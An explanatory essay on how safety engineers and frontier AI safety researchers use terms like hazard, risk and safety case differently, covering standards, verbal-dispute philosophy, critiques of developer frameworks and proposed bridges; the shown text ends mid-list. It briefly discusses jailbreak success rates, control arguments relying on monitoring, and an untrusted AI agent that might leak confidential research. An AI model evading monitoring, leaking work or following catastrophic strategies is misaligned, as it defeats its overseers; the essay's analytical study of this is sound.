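# How safety engineers and frontier AI safety researchers use the same words differently

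## Two communities and the words they share

Safety engineering is the discipline of identifying, reducing and documenting the harm a technical system may do where it is used. It developed around aircraft, nuclear plants, railways and medical devices. Frontier AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. It has taken much of its vocabulary from safety engineering. Both fields use the terms "safety", "hazard", "risk", "threshold", "mitigation", "evaluation", "assurance" and "safety case", but they often mean different things by them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that "hazard", "confidence", "risk" and "model" have a specific meaning in each community. An engineer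 and an AI researcher can therefore disagree about a sentence when they agree on the facts, or accept the same sentence while believing different things, which is harder to notice.

### What each community examines

Safety engineers work on systems whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. The examples in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines, reactor shutdown systems and train braking. Commercial aviation is the field's leading example of success. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person taking one flight a day would, on average, fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

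*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates safety engineering to around 1950, when space flight and some military programmes created risks that nobody had managed before. The first methods were for finding failures, such as a structure breaking or a chemical reaction running away. Methods for software followed in the 1980s. Autonomous vehicles then raised the question of whether a system is safe when every part works as intended, which engineers call the safety of the intended function.

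People inside the companies that build the system do much of the analysis, because it requires access to the design. Assessors then check their work, with more independence from the developers when the system could do more harm, and in many sectors a regulator makes the final decision. Approval usually applies to a whole product. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and looks at software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane.

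Published standards define safety engineers' vocabulary. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and other standards adapt the approach to road vehicles (ISO 26262), railways (IEC 62425) and aviation software (DO-178C). Many of them draw on *Safety aspects* (2014), a short guide that engineers call Guide 51. ISO and the IEC, the two international bodies that publish most technical standards, wrote it for people who draft standards.

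Frontier AI safety researchers usually examine a model before anyone has decided what it will be used for or where. They worry that it could manipulate political processes, evade human control, or help someone develop a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. McDermid and colleagues call this work "upstream" safety and the engineers' analysis of a product in its context "downstream" safety. Many upstream researchers work for the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Others work for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

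Frontier AI safety researchers take most of their vocabulary from documents that AI developers write. A *safety framework* sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A *system card* reports the results for one model. The frameworks resemble one another, but each company chooses its own terms. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", while OpenAI grades models against categories of "catastrophic risk" in its Preparedness Framework.

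Views differ within each community. Safety engineering includes both engineers who trace failures and a school, known as Safety-II, that explains safety by the ability of people and organisations to adapt to unexpected events. Among AI researchers, one group proposes "Guaranteed Safe AI", which would combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. This approach is much closer to engineering practice than most of what the developers do.

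### From harm to residual risk

The ISO/IEC definitions build on one another, starting with harm. The table follows Guide 51's definitions closely and adds a simple example to illustrate them all: a syringe pump, the bedside device that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate.

| Term | Meaning for ISO/IEC | In the syringe pump |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | The patient stops breathing after an overdose |
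| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A strong painkiller in a line that leads to a vein |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | A patient is connected to the pump |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The pump runs at ten times the set rate |
| Risk | The combination of the probability of harm and its severity | How often overdoses injure patients, together with how badly |
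| Residual risk | The risk that remains after measures to reduce it | The overdoses that still get past the limiter and the alarm |
| Tolerable risk | The level of risk that society, on its current values, accepts in a given context | The overdose risk that society accepts in hospital treatment |
| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | The pump's residual risk is no higher than that level |

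ISO/IEC define risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, but prescribe no formula for combining them. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has begun. Suppose that one infusion in 10,000 runs at the wrong rate, and that an alarm brings a nurse in time in nine cases out of ten. Then one infusion in 100,000 injures a patient. Adding a mechanical limiter that prevents nine in ten of the wrong-rate runs would reduce that to one in a million. The alarm and the limiter both lower the probability of injury without changing its severity.

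Whether one in a million is low enough is a judgment about tolerable risk, which arithmetic cannot settle. ISO/IEC explicitly tie tolerable risk to the values of a society at a given time, and treat "acceptable risk" as a synonym. The National Academies describe setting the level as a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and note that the same aircraft can have different tolerable risks in commercial and military use. The Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any airline passenger would today. On this account, something is safe if its measured or estimated risk is within the level society has decided to tolerate, so an unchanged pump can become unsafe if people come to expect better.

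Engineers identify the likely users, the intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee. They then list the hazards, estimate each risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. ISO/IEC put design changes first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last, because guards can fail and people do not always read instructions.

Even engineers differ somewhat in how they use these terms. McDermid and colleagues call the wrong dosage rate the hazard and trace it back to basic faults such as a sticking valve, whereas under ISO/IEC's wording the wrong rate looks more like a hazardous event. The UK product-safety regulator OPSS defines risk by the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. Still, the core has long been stable. The 2013 entry for *risk* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, has exactly the same definition as the 2014 guide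 and credits it to the 1999 edition.

### Eight steps from environment to assurance case

Engineers need to know what work to do and in what order, which definitions alone don't specify. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an eight-step procedure, simplified from the practice of critical industries, with an aircraft's autopilot as their main example.

1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the world in which the system will operate: the airframe, the aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, the people who will interact with it.
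2. **System requirements.** They state what effect the system must have on that world, such as holding altitude within a certain range. How it will do so comes later.
3. **Hazard analysis.** They look for circumstances, in the environment and the requirements taken together, that could lead to harm. The nose of the aircraft might pitch down without a command.
4. **Safety requirements.** They set constraints and acceptable failure rates. For the worst failures the standard is that nobody expects one in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of the type, and no single fault may bring one about.
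5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A fix can create new hazards: a fire suppression system in the electronics bay may itself fail. The work goes round until it stabilises.
6. **System specification.** They describe how the system will work. If this uncovers a new danger, it goes back to the systems engineers, who reopen the earlier steps.
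7. **Implementation and verification.** They build the system and establish, by review, analysis and testing, that it satisfies the safety requirements.
8. **Assurance case.** They argue, from evidence, that all of this is enough to support the top claim about safety. Whoever decides whether the aircraft may enter service can use the argument, and outsiders can challenge it.

A *safety case* is an assurance case whose top claim concerns safety. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The two communities disagree about how much the argument must contain and when work on it should start.

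Testing belongs mainly to step 7, verification, and Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident that resulted from a failure in that step. Investigators have traced the failures to step 5, and sometimes further back, to steps 1 to 4. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the software did what its specification required, but the manufacturer had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow.

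This sequence is hard to apply to AI in two places. Steps 6 and 7 are hard for machine learning of any kind because nobody understands in detail how a learned model produces its behaviour. General-purpose models also make steps 1 to 5 difficult. Those steps start from a description of the environment, but developers intend these models as components for a wide range of applications, so there is no single environment to describe at the time of training. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the people who build applications must carry out steps 1 to 5, and ask what claims about the underlying model would help them most.

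### From threat model to release

Frontier developers use a different chain of reasoning. They start with a catastrophe, such as an attack on a hospital's computer network, and ask whether a model could contribute to it.

The *threat model* describes the path from the model to the harm. In the hospital example, someone with little technical skill tells the model to break into the network, the model finds a way in and locks the patient records, and treatment stops. Researchers use this path to identify the *capability* that matters, here the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in a real network with little human help. They then design *evals*, tests of what a model can do or tends to do. McDermid and colleagues describe the common types, which include benchmark tasks that imitate real-world use, "red teaming" (experts try to make the model misbehave or to expose its weaknesses) and field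 tests under controlled conditions. For the hospital example, researchers might give the model a replica network and record how far it gets.

A result means little until someone has said which results call for action, so developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they commit to added safeguards or some other step. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind's framework defined its critical capability levels as "thresholds at which models may pose heightened risk without additional mitigation". It placed them in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the acceleration of AI research itself. One of the cyber levels was the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks. Developers also want warning before a model reaches a threshold, so their researchers have time to prepare.

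If the model reaches the level, the developer adds *safeguards*. Some change the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others work outside the model, such as filters on what users type. Google DeepMind ranked its deployment controls in ascending order: safety training and filters; the full set of current industry safeguards with periodic red teaming; a safety case; and preventing access to the capability altogether, which remained an open research problem. A parallel set of security controls protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters. The developer then makes the *decision to release*, choosing whether to publish the model, publish it with restrictions, or keep it back.

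Some links in this chain have an engineering counterpart. A safeguard resembles a guard or protective device, and a threat model serves some of the same purposes as hazard analysis. But the pump's engineers know the ward, the drug and the nurse, and they can estimate how often an overdose will occur. The AI developer has no particular hospital in mind, and the eval measures an ability, so someone must still infer how probable the harm is. McDermid and colleagues find that the frontier frameworks generally assess risk as an aspect of capability, independently of context. They decide that the capability levels are neither hazards nor failure modes, and that the nearest engineering term is "particular risk", which means a single failure with far-reaching consequences, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines together.

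### How the engineering words reached frontier AI

Part of the borrowing is deliberate. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) presents AI safety within the broader context of safety engineering and draws lessons from aeroplanes and nuclear power plants. The developers' frameworks then put words such as risk, threshold and mitigation into company policy. Following the AI safety summits in the UK and South Korea, sixteen major developers agreed to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had theirs when the agreement was made.

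The history of the term "safety case" is easier to trace. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Other industries adopted it over the following decades. In 2024 two groups of AI researchers, Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues, proposed safety cases for advanced AI, both citing the method's record in safety-critical industries as a reason to use it. Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if its developer deploys it in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, citing the UK Ministry of Defence, described it as an argument that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way".

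The term then spread quickly. AISI made safety cases a research agenda the same year and later published sketches and templates for them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus*, which many governments and researchers consult, took their definitions from the two 2024 papers rather than the engineering standards. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering side, think that much of the method was lost as the term moved into AI safety.

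### Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about the world

If an engineer says that a model is not safe and a developer says that it is, they may disagree about the model, or only about the meaning of "safe". The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to find out in his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*. He counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some word in it. His opening example, from William James, is a dispute about whether a man goes round a squirrel if he walks round a tree while the squirrel moves around the trunk to keep the tree between them. The man does go round the squirrel in the sense that he passes from its north to its east, south and west, but not in the sense of passing from its front to its side and its back. Once people separate these two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

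Definitions are often hard to extract from people, so Chalmers proposes a test that can do without them, the *method of elimination*:

- Ban the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
- Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, and where that disagreement is part of the original one. Roughly, it is part of the original if settling it either way would lead reasonable parties to settle the original too.
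- If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, it was verbal.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant are arguing about whether a street is quiet, and they agree to stop using the word "quiet". The landlord says that hardly any cars pass. The tenant says that music from the bar on the corner comes through the bedroom window until one in the morning. If each accepts the other's claim and they find nothing else to disagree about, their dispute was verbal. If the landlord instead insists that the music stops at eleven, they still disagree without the word, and they could settle the matter by checking when the music stops over a few nights.

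Chalmers has a variant, the subscript gambit, for arguments of the form "What is X?". The parties replace the word with two labelled ones, say quiet-1 for a street with few cars and quiet-2 for a street without noise at night, and check whether they still disagree about anything stated in those terms. The landlord may think quiet-1 sets the rent in this town, while the tenant thinks quiet-2 does. The gambit suits words like "risk", for which each community can supply its own definition.

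Chalmers calls the test a heuristic, and it has limits. Many disputes are partly verbal, mixing a real disagreement with a difference in usage. Agreement can be verbal too, when two people accept the same sentence in different senses. The result also applies only to the particular people in the dispute, so one engineer and one AI researcher may differ only verbally over "risk" while another pair differs in substance. And a few words may be so basic that nobody can restate the issue without them. Chalmers gives the example of a language whose only moral word is "good". If speakers can't use that word, they can't express a real moral disagreement. "Tolerable" may come close to this, because without it the parties will probably need "ought" or "acceptable" to say what they disagree about.

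Engineers have the same habit to a lesser extent. ISO/IEC advise drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives where they add no information, because readers tend to take "safe" as a guarantee that there is no risk. They recommend naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering".

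People who agree on every fact can still have good reason to argue over a word. If a lease entitles the tenant to a lower rent when the street is not quiet, the rent depends on what counts as "quiet". Chalmers accepts that in law, contracts and promises, settling a word can settle what somebody owes. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, go further and argue that such disputes are common. They call them *metalinguistic negotiations*, in which each speaker uses a word in a certain way to push for that use. For example, two cooks may agree about how a chili tastes but disagree about whether it is spicy. People in a kitchen stop adding spice to a dish that everyone calls spicy, so the cooks' choice of word affects whether more spice is added.

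Their more serious example is "torture". One speaker follows the United Nations, whose definition includes inflicting severe suffering to punish someone or obtain information. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting impairment of a significant body function. The first speaker calls waterboarding torture, the second disagrees, and each is right by their own definition. The argument is still worth having, because the choice of definition affects how a state may treat its prisoners.

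In a case like this, Chalmers can seem to disagree with Plunkett and Sundell. Chalmers sets aside any remaining disagreement that bears on the original dispute only through how people should use the word, so his test may classify the dispute as verbal. Plunkett and Sundell consider the disagreement about usage genuine and think it can be well worth having. Their views are closer than they look, because Chalmers also thinks that some verbal disputes matter, including those over "torture". Marques raises a different objection in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that a negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The objection has force, because people can argue over a label when no value is at stake and can disagree about values without disputing a label. To tell whether a negotiation over a word involves a dispute about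 values, one has to find out what each person would gain or lose by the outcome.

In frontier AI safety, a question about what a term means can also be a question about whether a company has kept a commitment. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, calls for a safety case at one level of its deployment controls, so whether the company has met that commitment depends on whether the document it produces counts as a safety case. If the term were banned, people would still have to decide what evidence a developer must produce, who may examine it, and which decisions must wait for it.

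## Three views of what the mismatch means

People who have studied the mismatch explain it in three ways. Some safety engineers think AI developers took over established terms and weakened them, so the public hears that a system is safe in a sense no safety regulator would accept. Many frontier researchers think they had to adapt the terms because a general-purpose model is too unlike an aircraft or a pump. A group of engineers at the University of York thinks the two vocabularies belong to different stages of one process, and that the two communities could work out how the terms connect. These views overlap, and safety engineers in particular disagree among themselves.

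### The charge of safety revisionism

Khlaaf (2023) made an early version of the complaint in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, six months before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The paper reached a preprint server only in June 2026, so some readers will take it for a new one. Khlaaf argues that terms from safety engineering and cybersecurity imply specific procedures, and that people who know this assume a developer using the terms has followed the procedures. If the developer has done something less demanding, customers and officials are left with what she calls "a false sense of safety".

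Khlaaf gives red teaming as an example. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to test whether its staff can detect it and respond. AI researchers usually use the term to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which the developer then uses to update the model. Khlaaf thinks AI researchers probably wanted boundary testing or stress testing, an established way to check how a system copes with extreme inputs.

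Another is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers start from the known ways a part can break and work out how each would affect the whole system. It works for hardware because parts fail at random and engineers have measured how often. In software, a design mistake produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. FMEA also focuses on single parts, so it misses failures caused by parts interacting. Khlaaf concludes that the method does not suit AI models, whose behaviour is even harder to predict.

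Khlaaf takes her remedy from self-driving cars, whose engineers specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car can operate properly. They do this because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. For an AI system, she would describe the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could enter or spread, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. A general-purpose model would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle.

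In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing traditional methods and terms with vague alternatives that make it easier for armed forces to adopt AI. They allow that some of the weakening may be inadvertent. Much of their argument is about who has the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. A military official who has to approve a system knows the safety case from defence standards, where it shows that the system meets a level of risk the developer did not choose. If a developer uses the same term for a document built around its own target, and the official approves the system because of that document, the developer has in effect decided how much danger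 soldiers and civilians will face. Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis and who held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends once the risk has been quantified.

Khlaaf and Myers West support the charge with the developers' own wording. They object that Google DeepMind's phrase "a robustness target set based on a safety case" is backwards, because the target has to be set first and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. Anthropic committed to arguing that its models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these objections apply to the earlier versions, and a critic would have to argue them again for the current ones.

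McDermid and colleagues, also safety engineers, read the same passage of Google DeepMind's framework more generously, as an unfinished safety case rather than the corrupted one that Khlaaf and Myers West see. The passage did not use their terminology for safety cases, but they found the usual structure implicit in it: goals, a way of breaking them down, and evidence. They worried about the aim of keeping incidents below a prescribed number, because any number above zero looks too high for a harm as severe as a biological attack. They suggested counting an "incident" each time a safeguard is triggered. A low but non-zero target would then make sense, because several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm.

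Other evidence comes from military use. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to create a framework for evaluating general-purpose models in defence. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force tested capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice, and ended by creating a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The US Navy's chief information officer had meanwhile warned that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and advised against operational use. In Gaza, the Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets, although such models are known to perform poorly in Arabic. It also used an algorithm that estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile phone data, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone.

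This is serious evidence that armed forces have used AI systems without adequate testing, but much weaker evidence about vocabulary. Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify an official who approved a system because a document was called a safety case, or link the phone-counting algorithm to any frontier safety framework. Task Force Lima is the most relevant example because its job was to decide what "evaluation" would involve, but military haste would explain the outcome about as well as borrowed words do.

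Khlaaf and Myers West also describe a harm to safety engineering itself. In early 2025 the US Vice-President, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants, which safety engineers help to deliver. Khlaaf and Myers West think he could dismiss the word "safety" so easily because AI researchers had attached it to speculative dangers.

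The charge would be much weaker if the officials who rely on developers' documents knew what developers mean by the terms, or demanded the traditional evidence regardless. Interviews with procurement staff could settle whether they do. The published record already counts against a narrower objection from Khlaaf and Myers West, that claims about avoiding catastrophe come without quantitative thresholds. One paper they cite as an example, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), requires the estimated probability of a catastrophe to fall below an acceptable level, and suggests 0.1% over the period of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) offers a sketch with a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a one-year deployment, the two limits differ by a factor of 10,000. Both are only illustrations,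 but the size of the gap supports the critics' deeper complaint that nobody with the standing to set such a limit has done so.

### Words for a model with no fixed use

A general-purpose model has no fixed use, some users may want to do harm with it, and nobody has reliable figures for how often it fails. Frontier researchers argue that they therefore had to change what the engineering words cover.

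An engineer could accept Buhl and colleagues' definition of a safety case word for word and still expect a much narrower document. The definition, taken from the UK Ministry of Defence, says a safety case holds only for a particular operational context. An engineer would expect that context to be a specific task, place and set of users. Buhl and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean the phrase broadly. For them, the most important part of the context is who can access the model and in what ways, and the context will often be a widespread release in which many people use the model for open-ended purposes. Their sketch of a safety case describes access but leaves the use open. Anyone with a free online account can reach the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff.

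If developers do not know the setting, they can look for a claim that is true in every setting. Clymer and colleagues call this an *inability argument*. For example, if a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, even after experts have trained it to do so, then it hardly matters for that harm who uses the model or where. To make the argument, a red team lists the ways users or the AI system itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks that a system must be able to do if it could carry out the real plan. The developers train the system on those tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and show that it still fails.

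They also have to argue that the training brought out whatever ability the system had, that the system will not become more capable while in use, and that the red team can find dangerous strategies about as well as real attackers could. Clymer and colleagues consider this last claim hard to justify. Users can connect a model to other software in ways that no red team has thought of.

Engineers normally study the operating context to find the limit on how much harm a system could do. In an inability argument, the model's capability sets that limit, which largely explains why frontier researchers talk so much about what a model can do. The argument only works while the model is weak. Once a model could cause a catastrophe, its developers need what Clymer and colleagues call a *control argument*, which says that measures around the model, such as monitoring, would stop it. Whether monitoring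 works depends on where and how people use the model. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability and later on control as models improve. If they are right, developers will then have to study the operating context, as engineers do.

Deliberate misuse gives frontier researchers a separate reason to adapt the words. A failure rate describes how often something goes wrong by accident, but an attacker looks for the worst case and repeats it. Clymer and colleagues therefore assume that some users, and some AI systems, will follow the best strategy available to them for causing a catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that misuse is not new, since governments have long had to deal with nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. Khlaaf had already described how engineers can treat a threat as one type of hazard and include security analysis in a wider safety assessment. That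 seems right, so misuse alone does not require a new vocabulary.

The critics have a harder time answering the objection that failure data is lacking, and Khlaaf largely concedes it. Model failures are novel and unpredictable, she writes, and nobody can quantify them the way engineers quantify failures in industrial control equipment, so it is difficult to say how much risk of a given harm is tolerable. Many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not work for these models either. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf's own framework scores each risk by multiplying the probability of a hazard by its severity, but she leaves how to find the probability to later research.

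Khlaaf and the frontier researchers see the same gap but respond to it differently. Khlaaf would narrow a system's use until it can be assessed, while Buhl and colleagues would have developers start writing safety cases now, with current methods, and improve them through practice and outside review. They add that even in the older industries there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

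Some of the adaptation answers objections that engineers had raised. Clymer and colleagues modelled their procedure on FMEA, the method that Khlaaf had called unsuitable a year earlier. They start with everything the developer intends to deploy, which may include millions of copies of a model, the software around them and the people who review flagged outputs. They state which outcomes are unacceptable, justify their assumptions about the setting, divide the whole into subsystems, and ask whether any subsystem could cause one of those outcomes on its own. Finally, they ask whether subsystems could cause one by interacting. This last step addresses Khlaaf's complaint that FMEA overlooks interactions, but not the problem of missing failure rates.

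Engineers have also tried to assess parts without knowing how they will be used. The ISO 26262 standard for road vehicles lets a supplier analyse a "safety element out of context", a component whose final vehicle is still unknown. McDermid and colleagues recall how hard this was for a flat electric motor, because the analysts had to consider every arrangement a manufacturer might choose, such as a motor on each front wheel and another on the rear axle, or rear-wheel drive only. The precedent shows that engineering has a place for such work. But while a motor has only a handful of possible arrangements, a language model has more uses than anyone could list, so there is little hope of finishing the analysis.

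A successful trial of Khlaaf's remedy would be strong evidence against the argument that the generality of AI models forced anyone to use the words differently. In such a trial, a developer might approve a model for twenty named uses, assess each one, block or monitor the rest, and still have a product that people wanted. The argument also stops applying once somebody has chosen a use. The forces that used AI to help identify targets in Gaza knew the task, the language and the setting, so the generality of the underlying model gave them no reason to skip an ordinary safety analysis.

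### Whether AI safety belongs to engineering at all

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also resist the engineers' claim, but by asking what the field should cover. They prefer to define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They contrast this definition with the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering.

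Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that calling AI safety a branch of safety engineering adds nothing to their own definition if it means only that both aim to reduce harm. If it means that AI safety has to use the methods that distinguish safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks, it excludes research that most people in the field regard as central. Their examples are theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reason to act in ways that harm people, attempts to estimate the resulting danger, philosophical work on what values an AI system should have, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. They add that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to the harms that autonomous AI agents could cause.

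Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that the dispute is only about terminology. The boundaries of a field affect which projects receive money and which experts governments consult. They argue that officials who listened only to people with recognisable engineering methods would miss ways of reducing harm. This is close to what Plunkett and Sundell call a metalinguistic negotiation, because the choice of definition changes what people do.

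The argument succeeds against the view it attacks, but few people hold that view. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some authors want only to apply lessons from safety engineering, and they find the stronger claim merely "suggested" in a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. Khlaaf and Myers West could accept the broad definition of the field and still insist that anyone who writes "safety case" should produce what engineers mean by one. Licensing is also a strange example, because licences are familiar in the nuclear industry. When Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss consequences, they compare imagined research communities. A comparison of real ones could count against them if those that insisted on engineering methods prevented more harm than those that did not.

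Harding and Kirk-Giannini object just as strongly to the frontier researchers' practice of defining AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems. They point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is what was in its training data, so separating social harms from catastrophes divides a single problem. Clymer and colleagues restrict "safety case" to catastrophes, and Buhl and colleagues also concentrate on them, although both groups present this as a choice of scope for one paper. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that companies could use the narrow sense to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Khlaaf and Myers West have much the same fear and would address it by holding developers to the engineers' definitions.

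### Upstream, downstream and the connection between them

McDermid and colleagues, the York engineers, hope to connect "upstream" work on models with "downstream" work on products. They set the two side by side in a table, which looks like this in condensed form:

| | Downstream: a product in its context | Upstream: a model before its use is known |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying science | Tracing how faults and failures cause hazards | Evaluating capabilities and refining the model in response |
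| Identifying risk | Finding hazards in the application, with their causes and effects | Asking what the model can do, and what that could do to society if unchecked |
| Controlling risk | Backup and varied components, protection against failures, very reliable critical parts | Testing, monitoring and feedback to improve the model, with safeguards such as input filters |
| What the other side could learn | The value of context, and of designs in which no single failure causes harm | The value of knowing what models can do, and of evaluating them as they change |

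They also found similarities. Both communities worry about what happens when a system works as intended. Evals resemble the analysis of a component out of context, and improving a model resembles building a highly reliable part. The upstream entry under "underlying science" is their own proposal, which they offered to prompt discussion. As far as they knew, nobody in frontier AI safety had suggested one.

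They use a humanoid robot to explain why the downstream stage is indispensable. The robot has the same capabilities in a care home as in a factory, but the dangers and the measures against them differ. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force and take great care over the control software. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

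The same reasoning makes them cautious about numbers. Engineers may require no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. Tests of frontier models have found that "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, succeed in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues say that whether this rate is acceptable depends on the context of use, although it seems far too high. The figures also measure different things, because one counts failures per hour of normal operation and the other counts successes per deliberate attack.

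To connect the stages, McDermid and colleagues propose adapting the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries. Its users apply a list of prompts to each flow in a plant, asking what happens if there is no flow, too much, or the wrong substance. AI researchers already know some general ways models fail, such as *distributional shift*, when a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. McDermid and colleagues would turn such findings into prompts for product engineers. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, the engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. They call these general failings "deviation classes" and describe the idea as speculative.

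Engineering ideas can also improve upstream arguments. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers might rely on trustworthy AI advisers to judge the safety of AI systems that have become too complex for people to assess. McDermid and colleagues see a danger familiar to engineers, *common mode failure*, in which two parts meant to back each other up fail in the same way at the same time. An adviser trained on the same data as the system it judges may share its weaknesses. This objection is useful whichever vocabulary one prefers, and is perhaps the best evidence so far that connecting the two fields is worthwhile.

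McDermid and colleagues describe limits to this connection. AI reaches people in three ways: as a specialised product built from a general-purpose model, as a product built without one, or through direct use of the general-purpose model. Upstream work needs to feed into downstream work only for products built from a general-purpose model. Someone who uses a chatbot to influence an election is using the model directly, so there is no product engineer to receive the results of upstream work. McDermid and colleagues would leave such cases to national AI regulators, who would also advise regulators of particular sectors, such as shipping. They describe upstream safety as a tributary of downstream safety that is also "a river in its own right". They also admit that engineers do most classical safety analysis by hand, which they consider unworkable at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI.

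Someone can believe that the vocabularies connect and still object to how developers use them. Habli, who wrote the upstream and downstream paper with two others, is also one of Feakins and colleagues, who complain that work on frontier safety cases neglects the through-life role of those cases. Habli, McDermid and others later developed a combined safety case that covers both the general-purpose model and the system around it. Khlaaf and Myers West, who do not think a connection alone is enough, credit this work with trying to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but object that it still contains no concrete risk thresholds.

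### Trying the connection on a frontier system

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tested the idea on a specific case. Frontier companies say they identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and Mylius found no systematic method in their frameworks. He cites Campos and colleagues (2025), who recommended that developers model risks systematically, using established practice from safety-critical industries. He proposes systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry use it to find ways people and software can fail to keep a system within safe limits, even when every part works as intended.

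Mylius took his scenario from a published sketch of a safety case. A company uses an AI agent to help with its own research, without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy, and wants to keep it from leaking confidential work. The analysis has four stages:

1. Define the system, the losses that those involved want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius lists six losses, including damage to the company's reputation, and works from a list of 18 hazards.
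2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Ask of every instruction whether it could be dangerous if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it wrongly, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or not long enough.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about.

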